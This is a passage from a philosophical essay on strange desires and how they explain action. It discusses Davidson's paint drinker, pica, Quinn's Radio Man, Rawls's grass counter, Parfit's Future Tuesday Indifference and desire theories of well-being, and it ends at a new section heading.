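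The argument for treating desires as evaluations also has a gap. Davidson says that someone who honestly asserts "It is desirable that I stop smoking" must have some inclination to stop, and he thinks it reasonable to generalize from this that value judgements can express all pro attitudes, though he grants that he has no short proof. Even if everyone who thinks a thing desirable is drawn to it, people may also be drawn to things they don't think desirable, as the paint drinker seems to be.

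Davidson's 1963 description fits the man who drinks paint better than his stronger view does. The stronger view is appealing because it fits a familiar picture of acting for a reason, which Velleman describes in *The Guise of the Good*. In this picture, the agent grasps a proposition that counts in favour of the action and acts partly because he grasps it. The cook accepts such a proposition, "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew", but the man rejects the corresponding proposition about paint. His yen, together with his belief about the tin, caused him to drink and explains why he drank from the tin, but in the harder case it doesn't show what, for him, counted in favour of drinking paint.

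### One odd desire among many ordinary ones

Davidson draws on his work on interpretation to explain how anyone could know that the man has such a strange desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains this work with a case from his teacher, W. V. O. Quine. We arrive among people whose language we don't know, and one of them points at a passing rabbit and says "Gavagai". We have to assume something about his beliefs, for instance that he has noticed the rabbit, to work out what he means, but we have to know what his words mean to work out what he believes. We can get started only by assuming that he is mostly right about what is in front of him and that his beliefs mostly fit together.

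This is the principle of charity, which Davidson thinks we have no choice but to follow. We can't assign beliefs and desires to a person one at a time, because the content of each depends on its relations to the others. An interpreter therefore looks for a theory on which the person is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. No theory will make anyone perfect in these ways, but if we found too much confusion in someone, there would be nothing left for him to be confused about.

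To say that the man has a yen for paint, we have to credit him with many ordinary attitudes. He believes that tins like this one usually contain paint, that paint is a liquid, and that he will have to get the lid off. He wants a screwdriver for the lid, and he would rather his wife didn't come in. When someone tells him that the tin is full of cream, he puts it down. We would expect all of this of anybody who wanted to drink what was in a tin, and it makes his one strange desire easy to pick out.

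Without that background, the man might open the tin but show the same interest when we tell him that it contains cream. He might pour half of it into his shoe, and say yes both when we ask whether he wants paint and when we ask whether he wants to avoid it. We might still call this "wanting to drink paint", but we would have no more reason to say that he wanted paint than that he wanted something white, wanted to use up the tin, or wanted nothing in particular. A person can have one very odd desire, and probably several, but if all of a person's desires were odd, we could not identify them.

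Charity also gives an interpreter a reason to look for a less strange desire first. Before we decide that the man just wants to drink paint, we should find out whether he thinks it is medicine or has accepted a bet. If every such explanation fails, and the desire to drink paint still fits the rest of what he says and does, we should accept that he has it. By interpreting him charitably, we will then have correctly identified what he wants, but we may still not understand why anyone would want it.

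### Pica and the eating of earth

Some people really do eat paint, usually as dry flakes from a wall, and others eat clay, chalk, soap, hair or ice. Doctors call this pica. In the DSM-5 (2013), the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the criteria are as follows:

- The person persistently eats substances that are not food and have no nutritional value, for at least one month.
- The eating is inappropriate to the person's stage of development. The manual suggests a minimum age of two, since babies put everything in their mouths.
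- The eating is not part of a culturally supported or socially normative practice.
- If it occurs alongside another mental disorder or a medical condition, including pregnancy, it is severe enough to need clinical attention of its own.

The man in the garage doesn't meet the criteria for pica. They concern what people eat, not what they want to eat, and although he has wanted to drink paint all his life, he has done it only once. The criteria also don't depend on whether the person thinks the substance is worth eating. Someone who eats chalk can have pica whether they love it and see no harm in it or are ashamed of eating it.

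The exception for cultural practices matters because in many parts of the world people eat earth, particularly during pregnancy. Someone might like its taste, texture or smell, even though an outsider may assume that nobody could see anything good in eating it. If a woman says that she eats clay because it is smooth and smells of rain, she has given a rather ordinary desirability characterization, like one someone might give for eating oysters.

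Another woman might say only that she craves clay, which would make her more like the paint drinker. We couldn't tell which woman was which by watching them eat. Even their answers might mislead us, because people asked to explain a habit may mention whatever merit comes to mind.

By itself, a diagnosis of pica adds little to "he wanted to eat it". The criteria describe what the person eats, for how long and in what setting, so to say that he eats paint flakes because he has pica is mostly to say that he keeps eating them and that his community doesn't expect him to. The diagnosis is still useful because it gives a doctor reason to test for lead poisoning and iron deficiency, and some warning that he will probably eat paint again.

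The diagnosis also leaves the desire in the explanation. A man with pica may search for flakes of paint, prefer those from one windowsill, and hide them from his family. He wants to eat paint and believes the flakes are paint, so he has a primary reason in Davidson's sense. The diagnosis doesn't settle what appeals to someone about eating a substance, and the cultural exception makes this especially clear. Two women might eat the same clay and describe its taste in the same way, but only one might meet the criteria, because the other lives where pregnant women are expected to eat it.

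A medical cause can explain why someone has a strange desire, which neither the diagnosis nor the desire itself does. People who are short of iron sometimes crave ice, and the craving often fades soon after they start taking iron. The shortage explains why a woman has come to want ice, but she doesn't chew it to correct the shortage, and she may not know that she has one. If she says that she loves the cold and the crunch, we understand what appeals to her about ice, and the shortage explains why it has begun to appeal to her. If she says only that she has to have it, the shortage still explains the craving, but we don't learn what, for her, counts in favour of giving in to it.

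## A man who turns on every radio and tendencies without a purpose

Someone who craves ice or paint at least feels drawn to it. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagined having only a tendency to act. In his example, he tries to turn on any radio he notices is off, but he doesn't do this "in order to hear anything" or to achieve anything else. Other philosophers retell the story about someone they call Radio Man.

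Suppose Radio Man is sitting in a dentist's waiting room when he notices a radio that is off. He gets up, turns it on, and sits down again. The volume is at zero, but that makes no difference to him. If the receptionist asks whether he dislikes silence or likes to see the dial light up, he can truthfully say no to both. He has a bare disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way without any view of what the behaviour is for.

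Quinn argued against philosophers who think moral thought rests on attitudes such as desires and preferences, which can't be true or false, rather than on beliefs. Many of them also think our reasons to act come from our desires. Quinn doubted that a desire could give anyone a reason if it was only a tendency to act.

### Quinn's argument

Many philosophers think that a desire is a tendency to act. Michael Smith, one of the best-known defenders of this dispositional theory, explained it by comparing desires with beliefs. If someone believes that the radio is on and then sees that it is off, the belief tends to disappear. If he *wants* the radio to be on, seeing that it is off tends to leave the desire in place and make him turn the radio on. One advantage of the theory is that it easily accounts for standing desires, since a mother absorbed in her tax return would still drop everything if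 her son's school rang. Another is that it puts no limit on what people can want.

On a simple version of the theory, Radio Man wants radios to be on. Quinn's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that to desire something is just to be in a state that disposes one to bring it about.
2. Radio Man is in a state of this kind, which disposes him to turn on radios.
3. This state gives him no reason to turn on a radio.
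4. So a state that only disposes someone to act doesn't, by itself, give him a reason to act.
5. But ordinary desires, such as a desire to listen to music, do give people reasons to act.
6. So an ordinary desire must include something more, and Quinn says that this is an evaluation of the thing as good in some way.

Barry (2009), in *Two Dogmas of Moral Psychology*, quotes some of the evaluations Quinn had in mind, such as seeing a thing as pleasant, interesting or decent. Quinn thought that someone whose psychology points him in a certain direction has a reason to go along with it only if he also thinks that this direction "leads to something good".

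Step 3 is easy to accept. If Radio Man is running for a train and passes a café, his desire for coffee is some reason to stop, though a weak one if the train is about to leave. A silent radio in a shop window seems to give him no reason to stop, and he might be wise to cross the street to avoid seeing it.

The move to step 6 is much less secure. Something must distinguish a desire for music from a tendency to turn on radios, but it might be enjoyment or a feeling of attraction rather than a judgement that music is good. It is also unclear what counts as an evaluation. Barry, who rejects the guise of the good, describes an ascetic monk who thinks all sexual desire is the work of the devil. The monk can agree that sex is pleasant, and want it, while denying that it is good in any respect. If seeing something as pleasant counts as evaluating it, the monk has what Radio Man lacks. If the monk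 must also see it as good, his desire is no better than Radio Man's tendency. That is hard to believe, because we know what tempts him.

### No reason to act, or no rational explanation?

Quinn claimed that a bare disposition can't "rationalize" an action, but philosophers use this word in several ways. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, points out that when Davidson says that something rationalizes an action, he means that it explains the action by giving the agent's own reason. Quinn means that it gives the agent a reason that really does count in favour of the action, even if only a little. So we might draw two different conclusions from the story of the radios. One is that Radio Man's disposition gives him no reason to turn them on. The other is that it doesn't rationally explain why he turns them on.

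An action can have a rational explanation without being justified. A man who turns on radios because he thinks they keep ghosts away has no good reason to do so, but we can still give a rational explanation of why he does it.

Quinn drew the first conclusion, which his case directly supports. The case also supports the second, but only because Quinn stipulates that the man has no further purpose. Josh May uses the case to make this second point. The man believes that the radio is off and so wants to turn it on, but we can't tell from this belief and desire what he thought favourable about doing it. We could make sense of him by supposing that he dislikes silence, but that would change Quinn's case.

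Even the second conclusion doesn't cover everything Radio Man does. Boswell reports that a referee for his article asked whether Radio Man at least walks across the room for a reason, namely to turn on the radio. It seems he does. If the radio were in the hall, he would go into the hall, so we can explain where he walks as we explained why Davidson's paint drinker reached for one tin rather than another. Quinn held that Radio Man has no reason to take such steps, because he has no reason to turn on radios. But this is compatible with the referee's point, since the steps make sense as a way of getting to the radio even if nothing counts in favour of getting there.

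### Does Radio Man want the radios on?

Ulrike Heuer has used Quinn's example of Radio Man to argue against the Humean theory, according to which all our reasons to act depend on our desires. *Heuer's Argument Against the Humean Theory* (2014), a blog post, describes two claims that Heuer thinks the Humean must accept. One is that a person can desire anything. The other is that we can justify an action, at least in a rudimentary way, by showing that it is likely to satisfy a desire. If Radio Man wants radios to be on, it follows that he has some justification for turning them on, which seems false.

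The post gives a short reply to this and a longer one. The short reply is that a Humean needn't accept the second claim. If every reason depends on a desire, it doesn't follow that every desire gives a reason, just as every lottery winner has a ticket but most tickets win nothing. This is correct, so Radio Man alone can't refute the Humean theory. But a Humean who replies this way still has to say what reason-giving desires have that Radio Man's lacks.

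A dispositional theorist could reply that Radio Man's disposition is too crude to be a desire. Smith thought of a desire as a state that underlies many dispositions to act differently in different circumstances. Someone who wants to hear the news will look for batteries or knock on a neighbour's door if the radio is dead, but won't do either if he learns that the station has closed down. If Radio Man merely reaches for the knob whenever he sees a silent radio, he is more like someone with a reflex, and the theorist can deny that he wants anything. But Quinn's story doesn't depend on his being so limited. He could also buy batteries, repair broken aerials and bribe a receptionist who has locked a radio in a drawer. We would then have good evidence that he has a goal, and could often predict what he would do next, but we would still have no idea what he saw in it, and he would seem to have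 no more reason to turn on radios than before.

The blog post's longer reply is better. On this view, to desire something, a person must be disposed to do what she believes will bring it about, and must have this disposition *because* she is disposed to take pleasure in the thought of the thing and displeasure in the thought of being without it. This definition narrows what counts as a desire but still allows people to desire anything. If Radio Man takes pleasure in the thought of radios being on, it is less obvious that he has no justification for turning them on. If he doesn't, which is probably what Quinn intended, he has an urge rather than a desire, and a Humean needn't say that urges give people reasons.

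Smithies goes further in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire* and identifies desire with a disposition to feel pleasure in something when one imagines it. We could test Radio Man by asking him to imagine a shop with a hundred radios, all of them on. If he feels no pleasure, then on Smithies's view he doesn't desire such a shop, even if he would spend all afternoon turning the radios on. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, separates desires that involve feeling from mere goal states, and thinks that many philosophers have confused the two. On the Humean theory that Mark Schroeder defends in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), desire also involves attention, so a person who desires something keeps noticing whatever might help him get it. Nothing in Quinn's story suggests that Radio Man keeps thinking about the radio when he has turned away from it, or that he is disappointed if its battery dies.

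These accounts explain why it feels wrong to say that Radio Man *wants* the radios on, at least in the narrow sense of "want" that implies some attraction. They save the Humean theory of reasons by giving up the simple dispositional theory of desire. This concedes a good deal to Quinn, who argued only that a desire must be more than a disposition to act if it is to give someone a reason. The remaining disagreement is about what has to be added.

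Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, think that feeling attracted to something gives a person a reason to pursue it because of what the attraction is like to experience. On their view, a desire gives her a reason only insofar as it disposes her to have such feelings. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, accepts that these feelings may matter but doubts that they matter because of what they are like, and considers their function instead. Neither proposal requires the person to judge that what attracts her is good.

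Suppose Radio Man now feels attracted to the thought of a radio being on. If he tells us that a lit dial makes a room look lived in, we understand him, though Anscombe would say that he has just told us what is good about having a radio on. If he can say only that he feels drawn to it, he has become like the paint drinker. Perhaps he now has some reason to satisfy his desire, but we still don't know what draws him to radios.

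A desire might also give someone a reason indirectly. Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, compares desires with perceptions. When it looks to someone as if it is raining, she has a reason to believe that it is, because her experience seems to make her aware of the rain. When it looks to her as if there is a pink elephant in the corner, the experience itself gives her a reason to go to hospital. Radio Man's disposition could easily give him a reason in this second way. If silent radios made him so restless that he couldn't read his magazine, he would have a reason to turn this one on, much like Alvarez's listener with the loose thread. Quinn could accept this, since a stone in Radio Man's shoe would likewise give him a reason to act.

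Archer asks whether desires give us reasons in the first way, by putting us in touch with something that counts in favour of acting. He concludes that nobody has shown that they do. On his account, a desire is a way of selecting one action over another, and it justifies the action no better than a coin toss would. If so, Quinn went wrong at step 5, and ordinary desires are more like Radio Man's than Quinn supposed. But even if Archer is right about justification, a desire can explain things that a coin toss can't. If a woman crosses the road because she wants coffee and likes the taste of it, we know what she hopes to find on the other side, which we wouldn't know if she crossed because a coin came up heads.

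### Dave and the intelligibility requirement

Boswell defends what he calls the Intelligibility Constraint, on which someone who does a thing for a reason must find doing it intelligible *herself*. She must actually have had some point in mind; it isn't enough that an observer could think of one, or that another person in other circumstances might have one. Radio Man fails to meet this requirement when he turns on a radio. He may know all about his disposition to do so, but this gives him no idea of the point of doing it.

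Boswell introduces the requirement with a true story that a man called Dave told on the American radio programme *This American Life* in 2002. Dave said that he had never considered suicide before and didn't remember being depressed or even sad. Late one night, he was walking down a quiet street when he saw a car approaching, and it occurred to him that he should kneel in the road and let it hit him. This seemed to make "perfect sense", so he knelt. The car stopped just in front of him. When the driver got out and demanded to know what he was doing, Dave said that he didn't know, and some twenty-five years later he still didn't.

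According to Boswell, Dave had no reason of his own for kneeling. Even if he later discovered an unconscious motive, it wouldn't have been his reason in the relevant sense, because he was unaware of it when he knelt.

Dave's story is awkward for defenders of the guise of the good, who have an apparently simple explanation of why actions done for reasons must be intelligible to the people who do them. They say that an action is intelligible to someone when she sees it as good. Kieran Setiya objects that seeing an action as good isn't enough to make it intelligible. The philosopher Joseph Raz had remarked that he couldn't choose to have coffee because he loves Sophocles. Setiya imagines someone who hears that a woman is drinking coffee for this reason, and protests that it makes no sense. Telling him that she *thinks* it is a reason doesn't help, because he already knew that and can't see how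 she could think so. Dave provides a real example of the same problem. He thought he should kneel, but when the driver asked him why, he had nothing to say.

We should be a little careful with this example, since Dave said that kneeling made perfect sense to him. Perhaps he saw some point in it but forgot it by the time the driver reached him, as we forget the plot of a dream when we wake up. If so, the action was intelligible to him while he was doing it, and his story doesn't help Setiya. But the driver asked almost immediately, and it would be surprising to forget so soon why one had done something so dangerous. It seems more likely that Dave only had a feeling that kneeling made sense, with no idea why it did, as people also have in dreams.

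### What a specific good adds

Boswell accepts that it isn't enough for someone to see an action as good, or as what she should do. He replies to Setiya that the person must see it as good in some specific way. If the woman drinks coffee because she thinks it honours Sophocles, we may wonder where she got this idea, but we can see what she is trying to do. Similarly, Dave's action would be intelligible if he had thought that kneeling in front of the car was the only way to save five children tied to the road further on.

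Boswell makes the same reply to an example of Derek Baker's, in which a woman has a blind urge to turn a knob anticlockwise that makes no sense to her. Baker then supposes that she also feels that there is a reason to turn it, though she knows that the feeling is misleading. He rightly says that this doesn't make turning the knob any more intelligible. Boswell gives her a different feeling. She is now locked in a dungeon and feels desperately that turning the knob will set her free, though she knows that it won't. Both she and we can now see a point in her turning it.

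To explain why "it would set me free" succeeds where "it would be good" fails, Boswell compares reasons for acting with reasons for believing. If someone asks why I believe that a bridge is safe, I can't answer by saying that it's true. I already take it to be true in believing it, so I need to mention something that supports it, such as the engineer's report. Boswell thinks that calling an action good is unhelpful in the same way. People who act for reasons are already trying to do what is good or worth doing, so "it would be good" only repeats that the action meets this aim, whereas "it would set me free" explains how.

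But a specific answer isn't always enough. Boswell borrows Philip Clark's example of someone spray-painting her left shoe. When asked why, she says that it will then weigh a little more than the right one. She isn't making art or playing a game in which shoes are weighed, and she doesn't understand why anyone would ask. Her answer is specific and probably true, but she doesn't mention anything good about having one heavier shoe.

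One might object that the woman who honours Sophocles with coffee is almost as odd as the woman who simply thinks she ought to drink it. Boswell agrees that she is odd, but thinks her oddness lies in her theory of honour, and that we would stop being puzzled if we learned how she came to hold it. He contrasts her with a man who puts a seventeenth green book on his roof because it seems to him that he ought to have seventeen there. We could learn the whole history of this conviction and still not see what he thought was good about seventeen. This seems right. Similarly, learning that a woman is short of iron doesn't tell us what appeals to her about ice.

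A harder case is a miser who judges that it would be charitable to give his employees a bonus, but is completely unmoved. He has a specific good in mind, yet giving a bonus may make no more sense to him than kneeling in the road made to Dave. Boswell suggests that the miser only assents to the claim that a bonus would be charitable, and doesn't really *get* its value. That is plausible, but it makes the requirement harder to apply, because we now need to know how a person sees a good as well as which good she sees. It also brings back something like the attraction that Smithies and Weiss thought important.

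Boswell's reply to Setiya is also a problem for some of his allies. They think that desiring something is already seeing it as good, just as believing something is already taking it to be true, so the person needs no thought about what is good. On this view, if Radio Man really desires that radios be on, he sees their being on as good. But he would see it as good only in the way that everyone sees whatever they desire as good, and this doesn't tell him what is good about a radio's being on. Sergio Tenenbaum tries to supply what is missing by saying that people desire things from particular perspectives. In his example, Sue throws stones at another woman's boat out of envy. Boswell replies that Sue may not know that she is envious. Her envy would then help *us* understand why she throws the stones, but she would have to see some other point in throwing them for her action to be intelligible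 to her.

It is less clear that the point she sees has to be something good. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, agrees with defenders of the guise of the good that there are limits to what a human being can desire, but thinks they put the limits in the wrong place. On her view, we desire what is naturally attractive to human beings, and much of this neither is good nor appears good. This fits Barry's monk and the woman who smashed her grandmother's plates better than the guise of the good does, and it is compatible with Boswell's examples. The woman in the dungeon makes sense to us because anyone would be drawn to the thought of getting out, whether or not she judges that freedom is good. Boswell also notes that his final argument would work equally well for any other property that makes actions intelligible.

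Yao's proposal also gives a natural verdict on Radio Man, since the bare fact that a radio is on doesn't attract anyone. A harder case is a man just like him except that he is delighted whenever he finds a radio on, and can't connect his delight with anything other people enjoy. We could say that radios are naturally attractive because one human being finds them so, but then the limit would exclude very little. If we say he doesn't really desire what delights him, we seem to be ruling out a desire merely because it is rare.

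## A man who counts blades of grass and the place of lasting interests

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) imagines another man with a very rare pleasure. He enjoys only counting blades of grass in park squares, well-trimmed lawns and other geometrically shaped areas. He is otherwise intelligent, and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems.

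Rawls introduces the grass counter while discussing what is good for a person. He thinks a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose after careful thought, knowing the relevant facts. This definition leaves open what the plan would contain, so Rawls adds a general claim about human motives, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle. According to this principle, people enjoy using their abilities, and they enjoy it more as the ability develops or the activity becomes more complicated. For example, someone who can play both chess and checkers will usually prefer chess, and someone who can do both algebra and arithmetic will usually prefer algebra. The grass counter is an exception because he is capable of hard mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass.

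Rawls concludes that counting grass really is good for this man, or more exactly that his good depends on a plan in which counting has an especially prominent place. We would be surprised to meet him, and would try other explanations first. Perhaps he came to dislike human company early in life and counts grass to avoid people. But if it is his nature to enjoy counting and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, counting will be "the end that regulates the schedule of his actions". Rawls wanted only to show that his definition of a person's good would hold even if the Aristotelian Principle turned out to be false, not to explain why anyone counts grass. But his remark about the schedule suggests how a lasting interest might help to explain it.

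A desire can last for decades without being a standing interest. Davidson's paint drinker had his yen all his life, but it affected almost nothing he did until he opened the tin. The grass counter's desire affects where he lives, what work he takes and how he spends every dry morning.

### What we would expect of a real grass counter

Suppose we see a man on his knees in a park, touching blades of grass one after another, and someone tells us that he loves counting them. If this is true, we would expect to find a good deal more than the touching:

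- He has equipment. He marks off strips with pegs and string, and carries a clicker so that he needn't keep the number in his head.
- He keeps records and minds whether they are right. When two counts of the same square disagree, he does a third.
- He has become good at it. He can tell two blades from one split blade at a glance, and his guess at the total for a small lawn is usually close.
- He notices grass when he ought to be attending to something else, such as a client who is explaining a problem to him in a garden.
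- Mowing annoys him. A mower leaves most of the blades rooted, so it barely changes the total, but it drags away his string and covers a half-finished strip with clippings.
- He arranges other things around the counting. He takes work that he can do after dark, and he once turned down a better flat because it was too far from a park.

We could not have predicted any of this if we had known only that he counted some grass one morning because he wanted to. We could also check most of it on a day when he isn't counting, so our evidence for the interest needn't come from the action it explains.

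The man's interest in counting blades of grass also gives him reasons for many other actions. He buys string because he wants to keep his strips of grass apart, and he telephones the council because he wants to know when the mower is coming. These actions make sense as means, just as putting a wet telephone in rice does, even if we don't yet understand why he counts.

We also know what would show that we were wrong about him. If we tell him that he has missed a strip, and he shrugs and writes down a total anyway, he doesn't care about counting the grass correctly. He may want to be seen counting, or just to be outdoors. If he counts railings and paving stones just as happily, he likes counting and cares little about grass. A seed company may have hired him, which would give him a reason to count other than pleasure. We could test Rawls's suggestion about human company by offering him a week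 alone in a house without a lawn. If he is content there, he was probably looking for solitude, but if he grows restless and starts counting the grass on the verge outside, he probably wanted to count grass.

A pattern of this sort isn't enough by itself to make someone understandable, just as it wasn't for a Radio Man who bought batteries and repaired aerials. Unlike Radio Man, the grass counter enjoys what he does, as Rawls describes him. Without that enjoyment, he would be no easier to understand than Radio Man, even with the string, the notebook and the inconvenient flat.

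The pattern can still help us find out what he enjoys. He might hurry through square lawns and linger over triangular ones because he likes working out how to divide up the corners. Rawls thinks people tend to elaborate whatever they take up, moving from each activity to another that uses the same skills and some new ones. We don't usually do this with tying our shoes, because we have better uses for our time, but a prisoner in a cell might invent intricate ways to carry out his daily routines. A grass counter who went on from squares to triangles, and then to estimating the total for a lawn with a curved edge, would be doing something similar. We would begin to recognize the pleasures of a hobby, even if we didn't want to take it up. He would also be a less convincing exception to the Aristotelian Principle than Rawls intended.

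### Whims

A woman waiting for a bus looks down at a tuft of grass, wonders how many blades it has, and counts forty-three. Then she gets on the bus and never thinks about the grass again. She counted the blades because she was curious, and we can understand that even though she has no lasting interest in grass.

In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan (2007) calls a desire whimsical if the person sees no value in the thing for its own sake and it has no place in her idea of what her life needs to go well. He is discussing desires that nobody can act on, such as wanting the sun to shine on some date in the remote future, but his description also fits the woman at the bus stop. She would hardly claim that the number of blades matters, but finding out amused her for a minute, and Anscombe would have accepted that as a sufficient explanation.

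Milligan distinguishes whims from other desires that we can't act on. A bereaved person wants someone back and can do nothing about it, but nobody would call this desire a whim. He also thinks a desire that would be trivial by itself can have a "borrowed seriousness". He imagines a man whose close friend has written a paper on the composition of some strange stuff on a distant planet. The man has no interest in the planet, but he wants the stuff to be what his friend says it is because he wants his friend to be right. Similarly, the grass counter's sister might badly want tomorrow's total to pass a million. She doesn't care about grass, but her brother has set his heart on a million. Her desire belongs to her lasting interest in him, and anyone who tried to explain it by an interest in lawns would misunderstand her.

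One might still argue that a desire can explain something only if it belongs to *some* lasting interest. Lenman's view that we understand people through large and stable patterns of desire might seem to imply this.

The woman at the bus stop is a counterexample. She moves a finger from one blade of grass to the next, mutters numbers, starts again when she loses her place, and is irritated when the bus comes while she is at thirty-nine. This takes about a minute, but it is enough to show that she wants to know how many blades there are and isn't just stroking the grass. She may have a lasting curiosity about small things, but we would understand why she counted even if she had never been curious about anything of the kind before.

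A standing interest is strong evidence that someone has an odd desire, but people can have such desires without one. The odder the desire, the more evidence we need. We readily believe that someone counted the blades in a tuft of grass out of curiosity, because most of us have done something like it. If she had knelt there for six hours and missed every bus, passing curiosity would no longer be a plausible explanation, and we would want to know what else she did with her time.

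### The man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays

*Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's description of a man who cares equally about all the parts of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. This odd attitude lasts all his life and shapes many of his plans, but seems to have no point. When he has to have an operation, he chooses an extremely painful one next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is merely part of a conventional calendar, so he isn't making a mistake. When Tuesday comes, he cares about the pain as anyone would.

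Parfit used the man to argue that a preference can be irrational without resting on a false belief. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared him with ordinary people who put off an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. A more distant ordeal will be no less painful when it comes, and no less ours. Most of us have this bias, which may be why it seems less strange than not caring about Tuesdays.

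Saying what is wrong with the man is harder than one might expect. *Examples of Irrational Desires* gives the natural answer, that he draws an arbitrary distinction and fails to treat like cases alike. *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) associates this answer with Michael Smith, and explains why Parfit thought that it wasn't open to philosophers who see rationality as only a matter of procedure, such as making one's preferences fit together. Parfit replied that a preference is arbitrary when no fact about the things themselves gives us a reason to prefer one of them. So we can't call the man arbitrary without assuming that the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain. This seems right, since the grass counter treats grass very differently from gravel and nobody thinks that he contradicts himself.

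We can predict the man's behaviour as easily as the grass counter's. He will make all his dental appointments for Tuesdays, and will pay extra to do so. But if we ask him why, he can say only that it will be a Tuesday. That explains as little about what he sees in the arrangement as "it's mud" explains about what someone sees in a saucer of mud.

Sharon Street defended him in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She thinks that a person's reasons depend on her own attitudes, and other philosophers use characters like Parfit's man as decisive objections to this view. *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (Bruckner 2016) summarizes her reply. Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics" and says our intuitions about them are irrelevant unless we have imagined them "in full and accurate depth". She claims that once we fill in the details of the person's life, we either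 see that his strange desires do give him reasons or find that we can't conceive of such a person at all. Neither outcome is a counterexample to her view.

Street's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) fills in the life of Parfit's man in two ways. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is happy to have the operation the next day, but on Tuesday he is horrified and tries to get out of it, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. If he knows himself, he will spend part of Monday making sure that he can't cancel.

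In the other version, a man called Indy is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he goes through a regular cycle, and on Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of burning coals. He seems quite sensible, since if he has to have a painful operation, he might as well have it on the day when he won't mind.

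But Indy's preference may have nothing to do with Tuesdays as such. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* describes him in a dungeon, unable to tell what day it is. One morning he notices that he no longer minds the pain, and infers that it must be Tuesday. Like most of us, he seems to want to have pain when it will bother him least. To find out, we could offer him a choice between two sessions in a machine that can give him any experience. The Tuesday session would make him believe it was Wednesday and suffer intensely, without his usual Tuesday detachment. The Wednesday session would make him suffer only moderately. Choosing Wednesday would show that he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would show that he is less sensible than he seemed.

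This is a good objection to using Indy in defence of Parfit's man. Street's method is sound, but the objection also shows a danger in it. When we fill in the details of a strange life, we may replace the strange desire with an ordinary one that leads to the same behaviour. We understand why Indy books his operation for a Tuesday only because we have learned that he wants to avoid suffering, which doesn't explain what someone could see in suffering on a Tuesday.

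Street could say that we can't really conceive of the man whose pain feels the same every day and who discounts it only because it will be on a Tuesday. We can describe him, and we could schedule his appointments, but we can't see what, for him, counts in favour of Tuesday. But we were in the same position with Radio Man, and we didn't conclude that there couldn't be such a person. Street's two alternatives therefore seem to leave out a third possibility, that we can conceive of someone and predict what he will do without finding any point in it.

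### Whether counting grass is good for him

Some philosophers think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Bruckner notes that critics of this desire theory often mention people with very odd desires. David Brink's example is someone devoted to collecting lint, and Richard Kraut's is a man who tries to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt. Kraut says that we fail to see why this is worth the man's while, and complains that the desire theory is "too accepting of desires as they stand". Both philosophers accept that a person could want such things, but doubt that getting them would do him any good.

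Bruckner replies that it might. On his view, satisfying a desire is good for a person if and only if she could give what Anscombe called a desirability characterization of its object. He starts with someone who wants to watch the sunset. If she says that the colours are gorgeous, we can see why watching it is good for her. If she says only that she was brought up to do it and supposes it's a habit, and can't add anything when pressed, Bruckner concludes that watching the sunset doesn't benefit her. He applies the same test to odd desires. The grass counter might say that counting is as soothing as a walk on the beach, or that he has come to appreciate how much the blades differ. Kraut's man might love hearing the icicles crash, and the lint collector might expect the size of the heap to delight her.

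The answer has to make sense to people who don't share the desire. A cult member who drinks poison and can say only that his leader told him to hasn't given such an answer. A heavy metal fan can just say "I like it," because we know that people get pleasure from music, but someone who collects goat hooves has to say more. Even an answer that mentions a familiar good may need more explanation. If someone wants to operate a jackhammer because it is relaxing, Bruckner would like to know how it is relaxing.

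Another desire theorist, Mark Lukas, accepts that getting what one wants is always good for one, even when he himself wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. He thinks this sounds absurd only because it is one tiny desire among a vast number of others. Bruckner points out that this doesn't help with the grass counter, whose whole life is organized around his odd desire. Other theorists count only the desires a person would keep if she had full information and made no errors of reasoning. But the grass counter could know exactly what else he might do with his mornings and still want to count.

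Bruckner's test resembles the one we have been applying to explanations, but it also requires that the person's description of what she wants is *true*. His example is a man who drinks powdered rhinoceros horn because he thinks it cures sexual dysfunction. It doesn't, so Bruckner denies that the man benefits from drinking it. The man's false belief still explains why he drank it.

Bruckner's test also depends on what a person *could* say, but an explanation has to mention what actually moved her. If the grass counter went out one morning only to win a bet, like the paint drinker who needed fifty pounds, his desire to count would still pass the test, because he could truthfully say that counting soothes him.

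The test is least convincing for people who can't put things into words. Bruckner describes a woman who wants to walk on the beach but can't say what is good about it, or whether any of our suggestions is correct. He concludes that the walk isn't good for her, which seems too strict. If she comes home in a better mood and sleeps well, most of us would think the walk had done her good. Her inability to answer matters more when we try to explain why she went, because we still don't know what appealed to her about going.

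A referee for Bruckner's article thought Bruckner had misunderstood his critics, who can understand why someone would want to count grass and still think that counting it is a waste of time. Bruckner answered that an activity with a comprehensible point isn't a waste of time, and that a critic who starts by assuming that counting grass is worthless leaves the desire theorist nothing to say. This is a fair complaint about how the critics argue, but the referee was right that whether we can understand a desire and whether satisfying it is worthwhile are separate questions. If Kraut's man tells us that he loves the sound of breaking ice, we know why he is out in the cold with a broom. Kraut could accept that explanation and still doubt that the man's life is going any better for it.

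## A tomb guard's 21 steps and explanation by role

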